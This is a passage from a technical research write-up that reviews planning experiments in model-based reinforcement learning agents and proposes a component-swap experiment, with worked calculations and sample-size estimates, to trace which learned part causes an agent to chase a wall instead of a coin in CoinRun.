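These are averages over three random seeds with ten test episodes each, and the button results vary widely. In humanoid running, the unguided planner clearly could not control the body. When He and colleagues removed MuZero's policy prior in Lunar Lander and Breakout, they saw a similar collapse. A crossed test should therefore begin with a simple body and a coin only a few steps away.

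The experimenter can also weaken the prior gradually, by mixing it with a uniform one:

$$P'_a = (1-m)\,P_a + \frac{m}{15}$$

If the agent switches from the wall to the coin as $m$ rises, and still avoids obstacles, the prior was holding it back.

The first two runs can score very differently. On eight simulated control tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its planner and 367 with the policy alone, while BMPC averaged 711 and 706. The policy and the planner thus seem more able to pursue different goals in TD-MPC2 than in BMPC, although TD-MPC2's policy could also score lower because it is less skilled.

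### Adding a planner to Dreamer

Standard Dreamer acts without planning, but its world model and critic are still available after training. An experimenter can add a planner that uses them and see whether the agent's goal changes. If the policy alone runs to the wall but the planner takes the coin, the wrong goal came from the policy.

The planner in *Dream-MPC* shows how this can work. The policy first imagines a sequence of 15 actions in the world model, and the planner makes five slightly different versions of it. For each version, it estimates the return $V$ from the predicted rewards and the critic's values, and then nudges every action in the direction that raises the estimate:

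$$a \leftarrow a + 0.1\,\nabla_a V$$

As in TD-MPC2, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence. CoinRun's 15 actions are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly like this, so the planner would have to compare sampled sequences or search a tree.

With this planner, the original Dreamer scored higher in all four tasks tested. When making a simulated cheetah run, for example, it scored 836 instead of 751. However, the planner also chose the actions during training, so the policy learned from different experience. The gain therefore doesn't show what planning adds to an agent that has already been trained.

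*Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) reports the cleaner experiment, which added a planner only after Dreamer had trained for 500,000 steps. The average score rose from 609 to 726 in catching a ball in a cup and from 640 to 701 in swinging up a pole on a cart, though scores in the first task varied very widely. *Dream-MPC* reports failing to reproduce these results from the published details. In its tests, a version of this method scored below plain Dreamer in three of four tasks, probably because it looks only one step ahead. Neither paper changed the environment or tested which goal the agent pursued.

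A planner can correct the policy only if the critic assigns higher values to better behavior. *Dream-MPC* compares value estimates in the dog-running task. A TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner ran poorly, and its critic's value estimates for that running were fairly accurate. When BMPC's much better policy controlled the dog, the same critic gave nearly the same value to every episode and greatly underestimated the returns. The critic of a TD-MPC2 agent trained with its planner also underestimated them, but by much less.

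A CoinRun critic that accurately values a policy of running past coins could be limited in the same way. A planner relying on it would assign no extra value to approaching a coin beyond its planning range, so the agent would keep running to the wall with or without the planner.

### How much search adds in MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues tested how much MuZero's trained networks gain from search. They set the full agent's score to 100 percent in each of seven tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and control of simulated bodies. Search at test time added only 7.4 percentage points over the policy prior acting alone. Searching much more with the learned model, at 625 simulations per move, gave a median score 4.7 points below the full agent's.

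They then replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, which raised the median score by only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. But the simulator also gave the planner information that the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

The most informative result came from a breadth-first planner, which tries every action at one depth before looking deeper and, in this version, ignored the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. Agents that did this performed far worse than the policy prior alone.

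An exact simulator makes no prediction errors, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic. They suggest the critic's values are less accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. The usual tree search mostly avoids those actions because the prior gives them low probabilities.

The experiment may exaggerate how badly MuZero would do with a uniform prior. Breadth-first search also used the highest value found along each branch, while MuZero averages the values. Taking the maximum of many noisy estimates favors overestimates. To isolate the prior's effect, the third run in the three-way comparison should keep MuZero's search and change only the prior.

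Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them in new mazes. Search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores leveled off well below what training on the test mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The exact simulator's better predictions made up for only part of what the policy and the critic had failed to learn.

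### How a policy prior could hide the coin

None of these experiments varied the goal, so we can only infer what would happen in a crossed test. If MuZero's policy alone earns most of the full agent's score, the planner probably stays close to the policy's choices. A policy prior that favors the wall could then keep the search from exploring paths to the coin, even if the critic and the world model are correct.

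MuZero's search formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that the coin is behind the character, that the only actions are left and right, and that the prior gives right a probability of 0.99. The search counts the value of an untried action as zero. After $n$ simulations that all went right, it tries left for the first time only if

$$0.01\,C\sqrt{n} > Q_{\text{right}} + 0.99\,C\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}$$

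where $Q_{\text{right}}$ is the rescaled value of going right, between 0 and 1. If it is 0, the search tries left only after 98 simulations. If it is 1, this takes about 4,800 simulations with the constants that Hamrick and colleagues used. An agent with 50 simulations per move would never try left. Exact dynamics would not help, because the planner would get perfect predictions only for the actions it tried.

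Trying the left move once during search might be enough to change the outcome. MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of the tree, which could lead the search to try that move. If the critic correctly gives a higher value to being nearer the coin, rescaling turns even a small advantage into a large one, and the search could then return to that branch repeatedly. But if the reward predictor responds to the coin and the critic doesn't, the search has to follow a whole series of left moves to the coin, and the noise affects only the first of them.

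Other planners depend on the policy to different degrees. TD-MPC2 normally considers 512 action sequences at a time, only 24 of them from its policy prior, so a wrong prior is less likely to keep the planner from considering alternatives. The planner in *Dream-MPC* starts from five sequences, all from the policy, and adjusts them only slightly, so it would be more likely to pursue the policy's goal. But if the coin is beyond TD-MPC2's three steps of lookahead, even a planner that considers moving toward it depends on the critic to assign higher values to states closer to the coin.

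## An experiment that separates the sources

A search found no published experiment that traces a wrong goal to one learned part of a model-based agent, so the design below is a proposal. Agents train on levels where two goals coincide, and a crossed test then separates the goals to show which one each agent follows. The experimenter then replaces the agent's learned parts, one at a time and in combination, to see which replacements change the goal it follows.

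Watching the agents is not enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, divide the return an agent loses into two shares. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that a planner produces from the learned world model, $\pi^{\circ}$ the policy that the same planner would produce from the real world, and $J^*$ the best possible return. Then

$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \left[J^* - J(\pi^{\circ})\right] + \left[J(\pi^{\circ}) - J(\hat\pi)\right]$$

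The first bracket is the loss due to the planner and the second is the effect of the world model, which can be negative because a model's errors sometimes help a limited planner. Zhu and colleagues prove that no number of recorded episodes can separate the two shares, even for someone who knows the planner and the learned model exactly. If the total loss is $c$, any estimate of the planner's share will be off by at least $c/2$ on average in some possible world, so no estimate has a better worst case than always guessing $c/2$.

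The missing information can be entirely about actions that the agent never tries. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right produces no data on what would happen if it turned back for the coin. Intervening can supply this information, but a split into two shares is not enough here. The world model in this theorem includes the predicted rewards, so the split would not distinguish a faulty reward predictor from a faulty dynamics model.

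### The nearest published designs

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the sources in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They ran 300 candidate action sequences in a simulator, resetting it to the same starting state each time, and compared each real outcome with a world model's prediction. They then split the prediction error into a part common to all the candidates and a part that differed between them. This gave them four versions of the predictions: uncorrected, with only the common part corrected, with only the differing part corrected, and with both corrected.

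The experiment covered four kinds of world model, including DreamerV3's, in four tasks. The error common to all candidate plans was larger in 14 of the 16 cases. Yet in six of those 14, correcting the error that differed between candidates improved the choice of plans more, even though it left more total error. The larger error is therefore not always the main cause of a bad decision.

Correcting both parts also helped to locate faults. In an arm task, the scores of another model, LeWorldModel, had a rank correlation of 0.464 with the real distance to the goal. When the model encoded the real outcomes instead of predicting them, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the error came from prediction. In a cube task, the correlation stayed near zero either way, which points to the encoder or to how the planner measures distance to the goal. But the experimenters supplied the goals, and the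 scores used neither a critic nor a reward predictor, so no agent in this study could have shown a wrong goal of its own.

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces a failure to particular time steps rather than to a component of the agent. The method takes an episode in which an agent did worse than its world model predicted, replaces what happened at some steps with what the model would have produced, and continues the episode from there. In one test, a PPO agent played a version of CoinRun in which some coins gave a reward of −10 instead of 10 but looked the same. The method found the steps responsible for the entire shortfall.

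The method also worked on a learned model of the game Pong. Correcting an average of 2.7 steps was enough for the model to predict the real result, compared with 6.0 when the experimenters chose the steps with the largest errors in the predicted picture. But each correction changes both the movement and the reward at that step, so the method cannot separate the dynamics model from the reward predictor. It would be useful for finding the moments at which the world model's errors matter, once a swap has implicated that model.

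### Agents, tasks and training

PPO, DreamerV3 and MuZero train on the same 100,000 CoinRun levels. In the first condition, the coin is beside the right-hand wall in every level. In the second, it is placed at random in 2 percent of the levels. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing this small share made goal misgeneralization much rarer in their PPO agents.

The first condition shows which goal each part learns when the data fit both goals. In the second, the data show that the coin earns the reward, but some parts may learn this sooner than others. A reward predictor only has to learn that touching a coin in the middle of a level gives a reward of 10, while a critic also has to learn that the states leading up to that coin are valuable.

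These agents learn at different speeds, so each trains until it collects the coin in 95 percent of ordinary levels it has not seen before. Training them all for the same number of steps would mean comparing a fully trained agent with a partly trained one.

TD-MPC2 needs continuous actions, so it is trained and tested on a version of the two-target arm task that Wan and colleagues used for Dreamer. A red target is in the left corner and a blue one is in the right corner. Touching the red target gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and touching the blue one gives no reward. In the second condition, the targets are swapped in 2 percent of training episodes. They are always swapped in the test, so the arm must choose between the red target and the left corner. Unlike in the original task, the red target gives its reward only once, because the planning test described below relies on a single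 reward.

Every agent then takes the crossed test, with the invisible-coin baseline and the check for lost skill. The experimenter also records how close each agent came to the coin, because stopping just short of the coin is a different fault from never approaching it.

### The swaps, in order

The order runs from the replacements that disturb the agent least to those that disturb it most:

1. True reward for predicted reward. A copy of the game carries out each plan that the planner considers and supplies the rewards, while the internal states still come from the learned dynamics model. Because this also cancels the reward for a coin that the dynamics model merely imagines, a second version keeps predicted rewards but retrains the reward predictor on crossed levels, in which the positions of coin and wall vary independently.
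2. Exact dynamics for learned dynamics. The copy of the game now supplies the next screen as well, and the agent's own encoder turns it into an internal state.
3. A critic retrained on crossed levels. It has to learn the returns of an agent that reliably collects coins, not those of the faulty agent.
4. A policy retrained on crossed levels to imitate the coin-collecting agent, with the encoder frozen. In MuZero and TD-MPC2, this replaces only the policy prior. In PPO and Dreamer, the new policy will take the coin if the encoder represents it, so for those two agents the swap is really a test of the encoder.
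5. A retrained encoder. This comes last because it affects every other part. The encoder learns on crossed levels and is then frozen, and all the other parts learn again from the original levels. If the agent now pursues the coin more often, the old encoder had contributed to the wrong goal.

Each retrained part needs a control part trained for the same number of updates on only the original levels. The effect of a swap is the difference between the agent with the retrained part and the agent with the control part. Without the control, the experimenter could mistake the benefit of extra training for a corrected goal.

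In MuZero and TD-MPC2, every swap except the encoder swap can be made in a trained agent. For PPO, only the last three swaps apply, and swapping the critic requires training new agents from scratch. In Dreamer, the actor must be retrained after each of the first three swaps, on imagined trajectories that start from crossed levels. The control actor must train on trajectories that start from the same levels, but with the original parts in place.

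### Why the swaps must be combined

Replacing one part at a time can hide a fault that two parts share, because correcting either part alone changes little. Suppose a MuZero agent's reward predictor and critic both assign high values to the wall. With true rewards in place of the predicted ones, the planner can identify a coin a few steps away as rewarding, but the critic still directs the agent to the wall whenever the coin is farther off. With only the critic corrected, the agent approaches the coin, but its reward predictor still predicts no reward for touching it.

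The table shows what the results for a full set of combinations might look like for this agent. The numbers are invented, and each is the percentage of test levels in which the agent takes the coin.

| True reward | Exact dynamics | Retrained critic | Takes the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 10 |
| yes | no | no | 20 |
| no | yes | no | 12 |
| no | no | yes | 16 |
| yes | yes | no | 22 |
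| yes | no | yes | 80 |
| no | yes | yes | 18 |
| yes | yes | yes | 84 |

The full table resolves a contradiction between two simpler tests. Someone who tried only single swaps would see gains of 10, 2 and 6 points and might conclude that none of these parts matters much. If they instead began with all three corrections and undid them one at a time, they would see losses of 66, 4 and 62 points, and might conclude that the reward predictor and the critic were each individually responsible for nearly all of the problem.

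The main effect of a swap is its average effect over the four combinations of the other two. For the true reward, it is

$$\frac{(20-10)+(22-12)+(80-16)+(84-18)}{4} = 37.5$$

For the retrained critic, it is

$$\frac{(16-10)+(18-12)+(80-20)+(84-22)}{4} = 33.5$$

For exact dynamics, the same calculation gives $(2+2+2+4)/4 = 2.5$.

An interaction measures how much the effect of one swap depends on another. With learned dynamics, the new critic adds 60 points if the rewards are true and 6 if they are predicted, a difference of 54. With exact dynamics, the difference is $62 - 6 = 56$. The interaction between reward and critic is the average of these two differences, 55 points (some statistics programs report half this number), which is larger than either main effect. The reward and the critic therefore both have to be right before the agent pursues the coin.

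Li and colleagues divide blame among time steps with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that would also work for an agent's parts. It averages what each correction adds over all the orders in which the corrections could be made. Three corrections have six possible orders, and the shares come to 37.7 points for the reward predictor, 33.7 for the critic and 2.7 for the dynamics model, which add up to the total gain of 74 points, apart from rounding. The shares are a convenient summary, but they don't show the interaction, so the experimenter should publish the eight results too.

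He et al. used a small version of this design when they crossed MuZero's learned and exact models with two policy priors. Crossing all five swaps would give 32 combinations. It takes less work to complete the eight above first, and then add the new policy and the new encoder to the original agent and to the most successful combination.

### How far ahead the planner looks

With a planner like TD-MPC2's, the experimenter can tell a faulty critic from a faulty reward predictor without replacing any component. The experimenter moves the coin from just inside the planning range, where predicted rewards affect the plan, to just outside it, where only the critic does.

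Suppose a coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9, and the planner plans 5 steps ahead. A bare wall is 8 steps to the right. The reward predictor is correct, but the critic values only the wall. It gives a state $n$ steps from the wall the value $0.9^{n-1} \times 10$, as if the coin were there.

First, put the coin 3 steps to the left. The planner foresees the reward on the third step, after two steps of discounting:

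$$0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$$

If the agent heads right instead, it collects nothing in five steps and ends up 3 steps from the wall. The critic values that state at $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and the planner discounts this by five steps:

$$0.9^5 \times 8.1 = 4.78$$

The agent takes the coin, although its critic is wrong.

Now put the coin 8 steps to the left. Five steps no longer reach it, so the correct reward predictor has nothing to add. Heading left takes the agent to a point 13 steps from the wall, which the critic values at $0.9^{12} \times 10 = 2.82$. The plan scores

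$$0.9^5 \times 2.82 = 1.67$$

Heading right still scores 4.78, so the agent goes to the wall. It would take a coin only if the coin were at most 5 steps away.

The opposite fault looks quite different. Suppose the critic is correct and values a state $n$ steps from the coin at $0.9^{n-1} \times 10$, but the reward predictor gives the coin 0. With the coin 3 steps to the left, touching it scores 0, because the planner expects no reward and the episode ends. Moving 2 steps left and waiting beside the coin scores

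$$0.9^5 \times 10 = 5.90$$

At the next step the planner makes the same calculation and postpones the coin again, so the agent stays beside the coin and collects it only by accident. An experimenter who recorded only the number of coins collected could easily mistake this for a loss of skill.

| Faulty part | Coin 3 steps left | Coin 8 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| none | takes the coin | takes the coin |
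| critic | takes the coin | goes to the wall |
| reward predictor | hovers beside the coin | approaches the coin, then hovers |
| critic and reward predictor | goes to the wall | goes to the wall |

An encoder that detects only nearby coins would produce the same behavior as a faulty critic. Changing the planning range distinguishes these causes. If the planner looks 8 steps ahead, the coin 8 steps away scores $0.9^7 \times 10 = 4.78$, while the best plan toward the wall scores $0.9^8 \times 10 = 4.30$. An agent with a faulty critic now turns back for the coin, while an agent that cannot detect the coin at that distance still goes to the wall.

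These numbers apply to a simple corridor. In the arm task, the experimenter would have to start the arm within TD-MPC2's short planning range of the red target, with the left corner farther away, and read the scores from the planner. The planner would also have to treat contact with the target as the end of the episode. Otherwise it would add the critic's value for what might come afterwards, and the hovering could disappear.

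### How the results can mislead

Parts from separately trained agents may not work together. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a car-racing game, agents trained on green grass and on red grass had entirely different internal codes for matching scenes. A critic that works with one code can't use the other, so an agent with a transplanted part may fail even if the part worked well in its original agent. *R3L* addresses this by representing each image by its similarity to a fixed set of reference images instead of by the raw code, but the agents have to be trained this way from the beginning. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) presents a way to translate one agent's code into another's without further training.

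A translation fitted only on levels where the coin is at the wall could hide what the experiment is testing, because those levels don't show how to translate a coin away from the wall. In the proposed swaps, the experimenter therefore retrains the critic, the reward predictor and the policy on the agent's own frozen encoder. When replacing the encoder, the experimenter retrains everything that depends on it. All retraining on crossed levels should also include ordinary levels, so that the network retains what it learned from them.

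If replacing Dreamer's critic doesn't change the agent's behavior, that doesn't rule out the old critic as the source of the wrong goal unless the actor has since been retrained with the new one. The experimenter also has to hold the critic fixed when replacing the reward predictor to test it, because otherwise the critic will learn from the new predicted rewards and both components will change.

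Exact dynamics can leak hidden information to the planner, as the simulator of Hamrick and colleagues did. In CoinRun, a planner using a copy of the game could find a coin that is off the screen, and a researcher might then wrongly fault the old dynamics model for not predicting something it had no information about. The main tests should therefore begin with the coin in view. The copy should also draw its own random numbers, or the planner will have access to the outcome of each chance event in advance.

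Exact dynamics may also fail to help because the planner never considers a good plan. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a learned dynamics model with the true one and left the planner unchanged. Success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent in a task with a cube but fell from 87.7 to 85.5 percent in one with two rooms. They had logged the candidate plans at two points in each episode. In 127 of 139 failures with the cube and 86 of 87 with two rooms, none of the candidates at either point would have reached the goal.

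In the coin task, the experimenter should likewise record whether any candidate plan reached the coin. If none did, an unchanged result does not rule out a fault in the dynamics model, the reward predictor or the critic, because none of them was tested on a plan that reached the coin. In that case, the experimenter should widen the search or use a uniform policy prior before making the next swap.

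### How many agents to train

Testing one agent on 1,000 levels measures that agent precisely, but gives little evidence about how an agent trained with a different random seed would behave. The relevant sample size is the number of trained agents, because testing on more levels does not repeat the training.

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in how often two groups of agents take the coin, say DreamerV3 and MuZero. The usual formula for the number of agents in each group is

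$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between agents that differ only in their seed, $p$ is the typical share of coins taken, and $m$ is the number of test levels per agent. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 stand for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With $\delta = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.2$, $p = 0.5$ and $m = 200$,

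$$n = \frac{15.7}{0.04}\,(0.04 + 0.00125) \approx 16.2$$

Each group needs 17 agents. Testing every agent on 1,000 levels instead of 200 would lower this only to 16.

The number of agents needed depends heavily on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured for a crossed test of model-based agents. It could be large, because some seeds might adopt the proxy goal and others not. If half the agents always took the coin and half never did, $\sigma$ would be 0.5 and each group would need 99 agents. Pan trained 20 agents of each kind on a task with changing rules and no such proxy goal, and the variation was much smaller. The DreamerV3 agents' success rate had a 95 percent interval of 6.0 to 6.4 percent, which implies a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point between seeds. At that level, one agent per group would seem to be enough. A pilot with about ten seeds per group would give a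 rough value for $\sigma$ before the expensive training starts.

Testing swaps in finished MuZero or TD-MPC2 agents takes fewer agents, because each agent serves as its own control. The factor of 2 drops out of the sample-size calculation, and 8 agents are enough if the effect of a swap also varies by 20 points between agents. An interaction is the difference between two such effects, so detecting one takes about 16 agents if the effects vary independently.

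Testing five swaps gives five chances of a false alarm. Lowering the false-alarm risk for each test to 1 percent changes the critical value from 1.96 to 2.58 and raises the first result from 17 agents to 25. With 25 seeds for each of the four types of agent in both training conditions, the experiment would require 200 trained agents. The 50 PPO agents alone would take about 1,500 hours on one graphics processor at the speed that Langosco and colleagues reported. A smaller version could use simpler levels or begin with MuZero, for which one set of trained agents can serve all eight combinations.

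The error margins should come from resampling whole agents, as Pan did. Min and colleagues resampled whole starting states, which was right for their question, but their intervals describe only the models they tested. Intervals from an experiment with one Dreamer agent and 1,000 levels would likewise describe only that agent.

### From results to source

The table applies only if the agent failed the crossed test, it kept its skills, and each swap did better than its control. "Corrects" means the agent now usually takes the coin. Rows that don't name PPO or Dreamer refer to an agent that plans while it acts.

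| Pattern of results | Most likely source | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes coins within its planning range but not beyond it, and a retrained critic corrects this | critic | compare the old critic's values with measured returns |
| The agent hovers beside the coin, and a retrained reward predictor corrects this | reward predictor | map the predicted rewards across a level |
| With the coin in view, exact dynamics corrects the agent, but a retrained reward predictor and critic do not | dynamics model | look for an imagined coin at the wall |
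| Exact dynamics helps only when the coin is out of view | none shown: the game copy leaks information | repeat with the coin in view |
| A retrained critic and a retrained reward predictor fail separately but work together | both parts | report the interaction |
| No candidate plan reaches the coin until the policy prior is retrained or made uniform | policy prior | weaken the prior gradually |
| No part retrained on the old encoder can detect the coin, and a new encoder corrects the agent | encoder | probe the old encoder for the coin |
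| True rewards from the game correct the agent, but a retrained reward predictor does not | tied: dynamics model or encoder | probe both current and imagined states for the coin |
| Dreamer's retrained actor takes the coin with either a corrected reward predictor or a corrected critic | tied: reward predictor or critic | train a new critic on the old predicted rewards and see whether the error returns |
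| PPO's critic overvalues a bare wall, and its policy runs there | tied: critic or policy | train new agents with a correct critic from the start |
| After a swap, the agent reaches neither coin nor wall and does not hover | undetermined: the swap may have damaged its skill | check that the parts share an internal code |
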